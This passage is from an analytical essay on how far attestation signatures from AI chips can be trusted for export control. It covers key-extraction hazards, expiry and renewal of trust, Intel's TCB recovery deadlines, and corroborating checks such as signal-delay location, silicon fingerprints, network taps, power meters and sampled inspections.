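The absence of public breaks is always evidence against a secret one, but the chance of a secret break still rises from one row to the next, because the adversary has been searching during the same years. With s = 1, this chance tends to α/(α + ρ), the adversary's share of all the searching. Time alone will therefore not vindicate a design unless public researchers greatly outnumber the adversary's. They do when the adversary is a small smuggler. With α at 0.01, the chance after five years is 0.3%, provided that the smuggler cannot buy a method from someone else. A state, however, may well do more laboratory work on AI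 chips than all public researchers together, since the price of the chips prevents most public researchers from studying them.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. One is that the public and the adversary are looking for the same kinds of flaw. If the public studies software and the adversary works on opened chips, the absence of public breaks is no evidence about his progress, and the chances after five years stay at 33% and 60%. Another is that public effort is steady. If serious study began only in the fourth of the five years, ρt is 2 instead of 5, and with α at 1 the chance is 29%.

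The value of this evidence also depends on discoverers publishing what they find. If the adversary buys half of what public researchers would have announced, ρ falls to 0.5, α rises to 1.5, and the chance of a secret break rises from 25% to 37.5%. Public breaks also become less likely, so their absence is weaker evidence that no secret break exists.

The shape s is a matter of opinion. If it were 2, the long-run chance of a secret break by an equally matched adversary would be 75% instead of 50%. A more basic objection is that the Gamma distribution gives zero probability to a design with no exploitable flaw. If the appraiser starts with a 50% probability that the design has none, the chance of a secret break does eventually fall toward zero as years pass without a public break, but very slowly. With α at 1, it is 10% after five years, still 10% after twenty, and 4% after a hundred. It is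 also hard to believe that a complex chip has no exploitable flaw when its owner can take it to a laboratory, though one might argue this for a small piece of startup code.

### Why a holder might wait

An operator who has a break may keep it in reserve. Until he uses it, all his attestations are true and there is no forgery to detect, but k is already high.

Axelrod and Iliev's model covers this choice. They describe an attack method by two probabilities. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if he doesn't. Each year he sees how much is at stake and uses the method only if the stakes reach a threshold he has chosen. If q is the chance that they do, G the average gain when they do, and w a discount for gains that come a year later, the method is worth

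V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV,

which gives

V = qG/(1 − wP + qw(P − S)).

The holder picks the threshold that maximizes V. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the holder gains more by waiting when stealth is low, when persistence is high, and when the largest stakes are rare.

"Timing of Cyber Conflict" illustrates rare high stakes with a die that pays 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. In this example the die sets a forger's stakes each year, and he values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain now (w). If he doesn't forge this year, his method has a 0.9 chance of still working next year (P, an invented figure). If the appraiser would probably catch a forgery, so that the method's chance of surviving use (S) is only 0.1, his best policy is to forge only when the stakes are 16 or 32, which means waiting three years on average. If forging carries no extra risk of exposure, S equals P and he should forge every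 year, however little he gains.

Forged attestations could fit either case. If an appraiser checks only the signature, stealth is high and the holder of a forging method has little reason to wait. If inspectors also visit, one discovery could lead the appraiser to reject all attestations from that chip model, so a state would be wiser to save the method for something important. Forging also tends to commit the operator, because once he has moved a chip abroad, he has to keep forging its attestations at every check.

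Governments do not always behave as the model recommends. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, fits the model well because it depended on four zero-day exploits that might have stopped working at any time, and its designers hid it carefully and used it promptly. But Axelrod and Iliev also discuss China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. They judge that China acted too soon, because its control of the supply would probably have lasted for years and using it prompted other countries to invest in alternatives. The model's inputs are also guesses, particularly the value of future stakes.

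Axelrod and Iliev reason that when more people look for flaws, each secret flaw is more likely to be discovered, so its holder will use it sooner and for lower stakes. By this model, AI-assisted searches for flaws could cause a burst of forgeries by operators who expect to lose their methods. When holders don't face this pressure, Axelrod and Iliev warn potential targets not to judge their own vulnerability by what they see while the stakes are low or moderate. A government might have a working forgery method for years and still report its chips truthfully, because it has no reason to use the method until an agreement begins to limit something it badly wants to do.

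## Confidence that expires unless it is renewed

An appraiser who trusts a key until somebody publishes a break lets such a government use the key safely for years. He can instead adopt an expiry rule, under which his trust in a key lapses on a date he sets in advance, even if nothing seems wrong, unless evidence from outside that key renews it first. To set the date, he only has to decide how large a forging capability k he can tolerate and guess how fast it grows.

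### How expiry differs from freshness and revocation

Freshness concerns the age of a report. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) translates that age into the distance a vehicle travels after its last successful check. When the evidence was as old as the checking schedule allowed, the system needed more than the 20 metres in its deployed design at every speed tested. More frequent checks shorten that distance but do not protect against a stolen key.

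Revocation works only against keys that are known to be stolen. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that signed fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists and asked verifiers to fetch a copy issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, twelve days after the attack became public. The sample verification tool that came with the bot uses a saved copy of the old list, so it still accepts the forgeries. Intel could revoke this key because the researchers had announced their attack. A smuggler would keep a stolen key secret, so the appraiser would keep trusting it until that trust expired.

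### Setting the date

Let k* be the highest forging capability that the appraiser will accept. If k starts at zero and the hazard rate λ is constant, k reaches the ceiling when 1 − exp(−λT) = k*, so trust should lapse after

T = −ln(1 − k*)/λ.

The rates in this table are invented.

| Ceiling k* | Expiry at λ = 5% a year | Expiry at λ = 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 months | 1 month |
| 5% | 12 months | 3 months |
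| 10% | 25 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 54 months | 13 months |

The ceiling depends on the decision. In the earlier example, the government that began at even odds would forgo an inspection only if k was about 2% or less, so at a rate of 5% a year it would need a renewal every five months. The rate is the weak point of the formula. If the appraiser assumes 5% and the true rate is 20%, k will have reached 34% by the end of his 25 months.

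He can revise the expiry date while the key is in use by treating −ln(1 − k*) as an allowance that is used up at rate λ. For a 10% ceiling the allowance is 0.105, and a year at 5% uses 0.05 of it. If researchers then publish an attack on a similar product and he raises λ to 20%, the remaining 0.055 lasts just over three months, so the key expires in month 15. The allowance lasts longer under good custody. In the earlier illustration, a chip under constant watch faced only software attacks, at 3% a year, so its key would last 42 months. If AI quadrupled that rate, the key would last less than 11 months.

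### What counts as a renewal

Confidence is not renewed by another signature from the old key, or by a new key that the chip obtains by identifying itself with the old one, since a thief who had copied the old key could do the same. Intel says that its management engine (a separate controller inside its PC chips) changes keys automatically over the network after certain security updates. Whether such an exchange would reassure an appraiser depends on how the server recognises the chip. If the server relies on a secret that the thief has also copied, the thief can obtain the new key too.

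Each of these candidates addresses some kinds of forgery and leaves others alone.

| Renewal | Forgeries it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| New key after a supervised reset | Those that use a key copied earlier from this chip | Deeper secrets in the fuses, and a repeat of the theft |
| Firmware update | Those that exploit a published firmware flaw | Silicon flaws, undisclosed flaws and keys already copied |
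| Physical inspection | Extractions that left marks on the server | Software extraction and most design-wide breaks |
| Laboratory re-evaluation | Design-wide breaks that the laboratory would find | One chip's stolen key, and whatever the laboratory misses |

A stolen vendor key calls for an audit at the vendor, and a borrowed attestation for a change in the protocol.

A supervised reset suits the chip that spent a month in an unknown warehouse. Someone there may have copied its key, but replacing the key now, while the chip is under cameras, would make that copy useless. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says a factory reset of Intel's SGX gives the platform a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. Elod asked on Intel's forum whether new keys, combined with a physical audit and a locked enclosure, would be enough to restore trust after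 TEE.fail, but nobody had replied by 29 November 2025.

Whether a new attestation key restores confidence probably depends on what the thief took, since it doesn't stop someone who has an H100's identity key. Custody of the server matters just as much, because an operator who gets it back can repeat the extraction.

A clean inspection lowers k without replacing anything. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 operators have extracted a key, and that an inspection detects 80% of extractions. Inspectors catch 80 operators and miss 20. The 900 others also pass, assuming no false alarms, so 20 of the 920 who pass can forge. In general, if an inspection detects extraction with probability d, a clean result changes k to

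k' = k(1 − d)/(1 − kd).

If k is 10% and d is 80%, k' is 2.2%. The next interval is shorter than the first because k starts at 2.2% instead of zero. At 5% a year, k reaches 10% again after 20 months, compared with 25 months the first time.

That calculation assumes that every route to forgery leaves marks. Suppose, again for illustration, that only six percentage points of the 10% come from opening the server, and the other four come from a design-wide break that leaves no trace. The clean inspection then lowers k to 5.5%, and the next inspection is due in a year. A laboratory can check for a design-wide break by trying to break the design. If it had a 50% chance of finding an existing break and found none, the inspection and the laboratory result together lower k to 3.4%. The laboratory's work covers every chip of the model at once, so it costs little per chip. However, a 50% chance may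 be too optimistic, given that about 80 evaluations missed the flaw in Infineon's security chips.

Repeating inspections also has limited value, because a method that escapes the first inspection will probably escape the next. Suppose extractions that leave marks occur at a rate of 4% a year, extractions that leave none occur at 1%, and inspectors always recognise the marks. After ten years of clean inspections, k is still 9.5%, all of it from extractions that leave no marks. It passes the 10% ceiling in the eleventh year however often inspectors visit. Reapplying the formula at each visit would understate k, because the formula treats every visit as an independent test.

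### Doubt that is not an accusation

Under the hazard-rate formula, k approaches 1 as a key ages, so an old key eventually looks as bad as one known to be stolen. The two cases call for different responses, and an official who has to explain a lapse to another government will want to tell them apart.

Subjective logic, which Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, does this by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to derive them from r observations in favour of a claim and s against it:

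- belief = r/(r + s + W)
- disbelief = s/(r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W/(r + s + W)

W is a constant, usually 2, that controls how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. With no observations, uncertainty is 1. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) stresses that having no evidence differs from having equally strong evidence on both sides. To turn an opinion into one probability, the analyst multiplies the uncertainty by a base rate, the probability he would assume with no evidence, and adds the result to the belief.

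Eight independent clean inspections would give a belief of 0.8 that a key is secret and an uncertainty of 0.2. If an appraiser counted a hundred valid attestations in the same way, the belief would be 0.98, but this would double count dependent evidence, which *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* warns against.

As evidence ages, belief can turn into uncertainty without becoming disbelief. *Is Uncertainty Always Bad?* (2018) models how people's opinions change, with belief and disbelief both shrinking at each step as uncertainty grows. In *MORE*, Osman, Provetti and colleagues (2015) keep an opinion at its full value for a grace period, then move it towards a flat distribution, which means 50% for a yes-or-no question. They tested the model on football results. If an appraiser is 98% sure that a key is secret, and we use an invented grace period of one year and an invented decay parameter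 of 0.9, confidence stays at 98% for a year, then drops at once to 89%, and reaches 78% after four years.

Neither scheme works for an attestation key without changes. Disbelief can reasonably fade for a football team that used to lose, but not for a stolen key, which remains compromised. If inspectors found a probe soldered to a server in the first year, that finding should still count in full in the fourth. The 50% end point is also arbitrary.

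A version that suits keys would let only belief decay. At 5% a year, belief that the key is secret falls to 0.82 after four years, disbelief stays at zero and uncertainty rises to 0.18. With a base rate of zero, meaning that the appraiser gives no credit without evidence, k is 18%, the same as under the hazard-rate formula. But the appraiser's file now shows that the 18% reflects missing evidence, which a visit could supply. If the visit uncovers tampering, that counts towards disbelief. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* similarly treats a failed safety indicator as evidence against the claim, not as more uncertainty. The operator's government will probably argue for a higher base rate, since at 0.5, k would be only 9%.

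The closest practical use of subjective logic with attestation is in cars. The European Union's CONNECT project collects attestation results and misbehaviour reports from vehicles, derives a trust level and compares it with the level a task requires, according to *Continuous and Efficient Cooperative Trust Management for Resilient CCAM* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results. The required level corresponds to 1 − k*. A later CORDIS summary confirms that the calculation uses subjective logic. *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), from 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, also compares a derived trust level with a required one. CONNECT updates its scores as new evidence arrives from a running vehicle, which differs from lowering them because a key has spent three years in a suspect's building.

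### Intel's deadlines and grace periods

Intel's server processors are a working example of renewal deadlines, at least for flaws that an update can fix. After fixing a serious flaw, Intel raises the patch level that a machine needs for a good attestation result. Intel calls this process a TCB recovery, where TCB stands for trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A machine below the new level gets a status such as "OutOfDate". Other statuses mean that the owner should change a setting or that software on the machine needs extra protection.

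The verifier chooses when the new level applies. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a recovery that began on 10 February 2026. It takes effect that day for verifiers who request "early" requirements, and on 10 February 2027 for those who request "standard" ones. Scott_R_Intel confirms in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that "standard" is the default. A verifier who never checked this setting could therefore accept machines with a published flaw for a year.

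*Act now* (Beekman, 2025), written for the security company Fortanix, reports that the different lists of requirements Intel treated as valid were once at most six weeks apart. The gap grew to six months for a recovery in March 2024 and to twelve for one that November. Until Intel began numbering the lists in a verifiable way in 2025, a cloud company could present an old one without the verifier being able to tell. Intel also describes how to get the longest possible grace period, by downloading the old requirements the day before the new ones appear and using them until they expire.

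Intel gives a fair reason for this. If every unpatched machine became out of date on the day of the announcement, companies that rely on attestation might have to turn away a large share of their users.

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, measured how long computer makers took to release fixes. An SGX machine of the older kind could regain a good status only through an update to its BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and the computer's maker had to supply it. They collected the BIOS updates of six makers and searched them for fixes to six well-known flaws. The median maker needed 52 days after a flaw became public to offer a fix for half its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. The survey counted updates that makers had posted, not ones that owners had installed, so installation took longer still. It also assumed that every product that could get a fix had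 one by the end.

Between the disclosure of a flaw and the enforcement of its fix, a verifier can't tell an honest owner from a cheat. A flaw in Intel processors that exposed SGX keys became public on 9 August 2022, and van Schaik and colleagues found affected machines still rated "TRUSTED" two months later. They registered one with Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its transactions private, and extracted the master key for the whole network. Intel had planned to enforce the fix on 7 March 2023, but after hearing from the researchers, it moved the date for some machines to 29 November 2022.

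Secret Network stopped new registrations on 4 October. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, on the SGX.Fail website, reports that anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine by then held a sealed copy of the master key and could extract it even years later. Someone appraising chips faces the same problem. Anyone who copied a key during a grace period still has it after the last machine is updated. The update fully renews confidence only if it also brings a new key that the old secrets do not reveal.

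Enforcement deadlines can also slip. Intel once postponed enforcement from 19 July 2022, aiming to start no later than 18 April 2023, because some products had problems with the updates. Mistakes that make enforcement too strict hurt honest owners. In May 2025, an error in Intel's service made attestation require a BIOS update when a simpler update should have been enough, as Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*.

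An appraiser can spread out renewals by giving chips different expiry dates. If 10,000 chips each need renewal every 20 months, staggering the dates means 500 renewals a month instead of 10,000 at once. Staggering doesn't help when a public break makes every chip of that model suspect on the same day. The appraiser then has to choose between refusing honest operators for some weeks and relying on chips that anyone might be able to impersonate. A lapse can mean only that signatures stop counting until the operator supplies other evidence, so the data centre need not shut down.

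Intel also has a stricter rule, under which trust expires even if no flaw is known. Intel stops checking each product for vulnerabilities on a set date, when its servicing lifetime ends. From the first recovery after that date, the product cannot get a positive attestation result under the newest requirements.

### Certificates with an end date

Google adopted a form of expiry for Android phones. In the older system, manufacturers installed the same attestation key in a large batch of phones at the factory, to protect their owners' privacy. Copies leaked, and people used them to pass off modified phones as untouched ones. Revoking a leaked key also invalidated attestations from every unmodified phone in the batch. Google introduced a replacement with Android 12 and required it on new phones from Android 13. Each phone now generates its own attestation keys, and Google's servers issue short-lived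 certificates for them.

A thief who copies a phone's attestation key can use it only until the key's certificate expires. But the phone identifies itself to Google's servers with a longer-lived secret, and a thief who has it can keep requesting new certificates until someone notices. AI chips could use the same arrangement, but the secret fused into each chip would be the weak point.

Websites are also moving to shorter certificates, partly because revocation works poorly on the web. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a website's certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit dropped to 200 days in March 2026. Once it reaches 47 days, owners will have to automate renewal. That is harmless for a website, but it shows how renewal can become a formality. The issuer checks that the applicant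 still controls the website's address, but the owner may submit the same key again, so a thief who has that key can use the new certificate too.

A formality is a check with a low d in the inspection formula. A clean result at d = 10% lowers k only from 10% to 9.1%. An appraiser who records "renewed" and assumes the usual 2.2% would understate k by a factor of four, so he should record the method and his estimate of d along with the date. Renewal can also lapse without consequence. PowerDVD, a program that plays encrypted films, accepted SGX machines whose status was out of date because few of its users would install BIOS updates. Van Schaik and colleagues used the 2018 Foreshadow attack to extract attestation keys from one such machine.

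Formal security certificates expire more slowly. A validation under FIPS 140, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, normally lasts five years, as does a Common Criteria certificate. These certificates cover a design, so renewing them addresses flaws in the whole design, not the theft of one chip's key. With λ at 5%, k reaches 22% in five years and would pass a 10% ceiling almost three years before the certificate expired. The five-year term looks more like an administrative convention than an estimate of how quickly designs are broken.

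NIST also set a single date, 21 September 2026, for moving all remaining certificates under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, to a historical list. Agencies may keep using the modules they cover in existing systems if they accept the risk. This spares agencies from having to replace working equipment immediately, but an export regulator could not sensibly let a suspect make the same choice.

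### Fixed dates and surprise visits

Publishing the inspection schedule lets an operator plan cheating around it. If inspectors come every 20 months, an operator can send chips abroad the week after a visit, forge their attestations for a year, and return the chips before the next visit.

Suppose the inspectorate instead draws lots every month, with a 5% chance of a visit. The average gap is still 20 months, but the chance of a visit during a twelve-month diversion rises from zero to 46%. However, there is a 13% chance of no visit for 40 months, by which time k would be far above its ceiling. The inspectorate can prevent such long gaps by also visiting at month 20 if the lots haven't produced a visit by then. The average gap then falls to about 13 months, which requires roughly 56% more visits. Towards the end of a long gap, the operator knows that a visit is coming, but he can't count on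 a full year without one.

Staggered renewal dates provide some of the surprise without extra visits, because inspectors who renew 500 chips a month are already in the building every month. They should choose the chips on arrival, because if each chip's date were published, the operator would only need to have that month's chips ready.

Randomly timed inspections work better against moving chips than against stealing keys. A fifteen-minute extraction will almost never coincide with a visit, so inspectors have to recognise the marks it leaves, and a software extraction may leave none. With a week's warning, an operator could tidy up a server he had opened, which lowers d, but might find it harder to bring a thousand chips back from another country.

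## When a second source of evidence should be required

A check corroborates an attestation only if it would still catch someone who can forge the attestation. A visit to the data centre can expose an operator whose attestations all verify, because an inspector can count chips without the operator's keys. Some other checks do not count as corroboration, because a forger would pass them as easily as the signature check.

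### Multiplying k by m

Let m be the probability that a cheat who has forged a valid attestation also passes the second check. A cheat then passes both with probability k × m. If honest operators always pass,

odds of cheating afterwards = odds of cheating before × k × m.

Suppose that 20% of operators cheat and k is 0.2. A valid attestation lowers the probability of cheating to 4.8%. If the operator also passes a check with m = 0.3, the probability falls to 1.5%, but with m = 0.9 it falls only to 4.3%. The 1/k limit on what one key's signatures can prove becomes 1/(k × m), so a check with m = 1 adds nothing.

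An appraiser who estimates m by trying out the second check on ordinary cheats will set it too low, because money and skill help with both forging and passing the second check. Suppose that 20 of 100 cheats can forge, 10 of the 100 can pass the second check, and nine of those 10 are also among the 20 forgers. The correct m is the share of forgers who can pass the second check, which is 9/20, or 0.45, and the probability of cheating after both checks is 2.2%. Using the share of all cheats instead would give an m of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5%.

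### Why separate checks fail together

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and comparing the outputs. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed why the versions would tend to fail together even if the teams never spoke. Some inputs are harder than others. Let h be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. Two teams' programs both fail on that input with probability h², so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of h² across inputs, which equals

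(average of h)² + variance of h.

This is more than the square of the single-program failure rate unless every input is equally hard.

Operators differ in their ability to defeat checks, much as inputs differ in difficulty. Suppose one in ten cheating operators is a state with a 50% chance of defeating each of two checks, and the other nine can defeat neither. For any one operator, the checks are independent. Across all cheating operators, k is 5%, but m is 50% because only states can forge the attestation. An appraiser who assumed independence would wrongly set m at 5%.

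Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem from the same specification, and each version was run on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but they failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict, partly because different students had made similar mistakes. The experiment shows that programs written separately can still fail on the same cases, so multiplying the failure rates of two checks can make the pair look more reliable than it is. A single student exercise can't measure how strongly checks on AI chips depend on each other.

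Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies this reasoning to verification equipment. Computers that check each other's outputs provide security only if they have different vulnerabilities, so they need to use parts from different suppliers and share little code.

The IAEA has a long-standing rule for such cases, called dual containment and surveillance. Two devices, typically a seal and a camera, cover each plausible route for diverting nuclear material. They must work independently, and no single failure or method of tampering may defeat both. The agency wants the devices to use different physical principles because someone who has learned to reopen a seal without leaving marks can probably do the same to a second seal of that type, but that skill won't help with a camera. The agency uses dual systems mainly where material is hard to measure again,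 such as spent fuel in storage, and having them allows it to re-measure less often.

By the same standard, two signatures from one chip count as one device. So does any second check that relies on the chip's key to identify which chip answered.

### Location by signal delay

The best-known proposal for locating chips has this problem. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the challenge was sent must come from within about 100 kilometres. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be.

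*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 500 landmarks gave good accuracy worldwide. An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive early. Delays enlarge the area where the chip could be, possibly to the whole globe, which AI Frontiers notes would itself look suspicious.

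However, the landmark identifies the chip by its key. An operator who has copied the key can ship the chip abroad and use an ordinary computer in the approved building to answer on time with a valid signature. This makes m close to 1 for a stolen key, but m is low for a relay, because forwarding the challenge to another country and back delays the reply.

Suppose that 20 of 100 cheats can return a valid attestation, 14 by relaying the challenge to the exported chip and six by using a copied key. The delay check catches the 14 relays but misses the six copied keys, so m is 6/20, or 0.3. If only two relay and 18 have copied keys, m is 18/20, or 0.9. The same check can therefore be good corroboration while nobody can extract keys, but add almost nothing once a method for extracting them spreads.

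Location results from NVIDIA's own software may not be independent of the attestation. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, which relays a Reuters report, the software combines reply times with the chips' confidential-computing features, which include the attestation key. An auditor who receives both an attestation and a location would then have two results that depend on one key. Delay measurements also give little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, according to Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

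### Fingerprints from the silicon

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying a chip by the slight physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, instead of by its key. In their test, the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it serves as the fingerprint. The verifier supplies a seed, a number that changes the timing of the race. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, which rules out replay as a nonce does. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its fingerprints for many seeds.

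Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 chips and ran the function ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They put eight of the ten runs in a register and compared the other two against it. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified every chip (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). Earlier, *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used a web browser to tell apart devices that existing methods could not distinguish.

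These tests are small. In a fleet of 10,000 chips checked daily, an error rate of 1.2% would cause 120 false mismatches a day, and the result for paired runs does not rule out 150. Picking the closest of 24 registered chips is also easier than the real task, in which the verifier must reject unregistered chips. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and temperature changes.

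Timing is another difficulty, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who shortened the run by 1%, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres. Registration would also take the maker more than nine hours per chip before sale, because daily checks over four years need about 1,460 seeds, with eight runs per seed. Monthly checks would reduce this to 19 minutes.

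For a key thief, m could still be low, since the copied key doesn't help him predict the race. He would have to steal the register or simulate the chip quickly enough. Tee and Happel say that ruling out simulation would probably take several rounds of attack and redesign. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting functions, so that an operator who has beaten the known ones may still face a new one. Any value of m is a guess until somebody has tested the method against such attacks.

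Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, also do without a vendor key. Their program measures how long each processing unit takes to reach each region of the chip's memory and condenses the resulting map into a small certificate. They tested it on five rented chips. One chip's map barely changed during six hours at full load. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and its map showed 74 processing units on each piece and a delay of 30 clock cycles for crossing between them, so a provider could not easily pass off an older model as a B200. To check location, they also timed signals from a public network of measurement probes. After they discarded one faulty probe, the other 168 placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. A cruder measurement of a machine in Sofia, using 30 landmarks,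 could not rule out Reykjavik.

The identity test is less convincing. The program told two chips apart perfectly, but they were different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that it could separate two chips of the same model. An operator who controls the computer might also record a map that stays the same and send it back later. Alpay and Alpay say that the method is not tamper-proof and recommend it for cooperative hosts. A tenant can learn a good deal by running the program on a rented machine, but an appraiser who depends on a suspect to run it should assume that m is high.

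### Custody statements

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out the format for custody statements under Intel's scheme, in which an owner signs for a particular machine. The verifier matches the statement to the identity in the attestation, and does not have to trust the attestation service or the platform's own reports about who owns it. *Mind the Gap* describes a similar protocol that combines a root of trust from the chipmaker with one from the data-centre operator.

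Someone who has copied a chip's key can often pretend that his basement computer is in a guarded data centre. Requiring a custody statement prevents this, because he doesn't have the owner's key to sign it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google's attestations for Intel-based virtual machines carried no Google signature, and that anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and get attestations that looked the same. Microsoft's cloud provided such a signature. Intel's scheme was still optional, and the tools for it had not shipped.

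The value of m depends on who signs. It is 1 if the suspect signs. A landlord who rents space to many companies and gains nothing from a tenant's smuggling is a better witness, so m might be 0.3. But the landlord may know only that the server is in its rack, not whether the tenant has opened it. Intel's scheme covers processors, not AI chips, so the appraiser would also need separate evidence that the processor and the AI chip are in the same server.

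### Network taps and power meters

Equipment around the chips can supply evidence that does not pass through them. A network tap copies the data travelling between servers. In Cankaya's design, the tap sends the verifier only hashes of that data, and the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers in the operator's own building. Those computers rerun the declared work and report whether the results agree.

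An operator who has shipped chips abroad and forged their attestations therefore has to account for work the chips never did. He could declare them idle, but a thousand expensive chips sitting idle for months would look suspicious. He could also route traffic around the tap, which is why Cankaya's design needs guards, cameras or sensors. Baker and colleagues found that tapping every link between AI chips would require changes to the hardware beside them, and that taps farther away would capture only part of the traffic.

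Power meters are simpler. Suppose that 10,000 chips draw 700 watts each, or 7 megawatts in all. If 1,000 of them are missing, consumption is 10% too low. An estimate with a 5% error would reveal that gap, but not a gap of 100 chips. The operator could also hide the gap by running electric heaters. So although a reading of total power doesn't depend on the chip's key, m may still be high for an operator who thinks of this. Baker and colleagues would therefore also compare the detailed pattern of consumption with the declared work, though they list the necessary modelling as an unsolved problem. Precise results might require a sensor on every AI chip, or millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less exact.

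### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. Suppose an operator has tampered with a fraction p of his chips, and an inspector picks n of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of being an untouched chip, so all n are untouched with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1% and n is 300, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1%. Cankaya also calculates this chance for other sample sizes.

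| Chips inspected | 1% tampered with | 0.1% tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

Fleet size hardly matters once the fleet is much larger than the sample. Inspecting 300 chips is about as informative for a fleet of a million as for one of 10,000.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises tampering in every tampered chip he examines. If he notices it with probability d, p becomes p × d. With p at 1%, a d of 80% lowers the chance of detecting tampering in a sample of 300 chips from 95% to 91%, and a d of 10% lowers it to 26%. If the operator extracted the keys with software and left no marks, d is zero, and the inspector would find nothing even if he examined all 10,000 chips.

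Missing chips are easier to detect than opened ones. In the earlier example, an operator has secretly moved 1,000 of his 10,000 chips abroad. If an inspector draws 30 serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 30 are present is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. Finding all 30 therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 24 in favour of honesty. The 10,000 valid signatures had a ratio of about 50, because a single design-wide break could account for all of them. An operator who can forge signatures still cannot show the inspector chips that are abroad, so the appraiser can multiply the two ratios to get about 1,200.

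Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the register is complete and the inspector chooses the sample. A chip left off the register can't be sampled, and an operator who chooses the sample will pick chips that pass. The operator might also move a missing chip's label to another chip. Having the relabeled chip sign a challenge on the spot may not reveal the swap, because a forger with the missing chip's key could supply the correct signature. Comparing the chip with a fingerprint recorded before the sale would be better evidence.

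Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too costly and labour-intensive for routine use, and best suited to high-risk exports. The US export-control bureau has a small budget, and Avellar thinks the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. One option is to accredit private auditors. A video walkthrough costs less than an inspection, but an operator can stage it or generate a false feed with AI.

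Avellar also suggests checking signal delay first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This saves money when smugglers are careless, but a forger with a copied key produces no anomaly. Inspectors who wait for one will never visit him, so they need to make some visits at random.

### Whether to rely on the chip's key at all

Researchers disagree about how much a verification system should depend on the chip. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they call largely independent: the chip's security features, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully, though for the technical layers this depends on unfinished research. The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones, because anyone who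 helps design or carry out an attack on the chips might reveal it. This protection is weaker when the attackers are a small, carefully vetted group.

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would not rely on a signing key, a seal or a fingerprint as the only defence against tampering, mainly because rival states cannot prove that a complex chip is free of hidden flaws. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya's evidence comes from taps and from rerunning declared work on three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, whose outputs must match before any result is released.

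In terms of the formula, Baker and colleagues multiply k by several values of m, while Cankaya in effect sets k to 1 and requires the other checks to be good enough without it.

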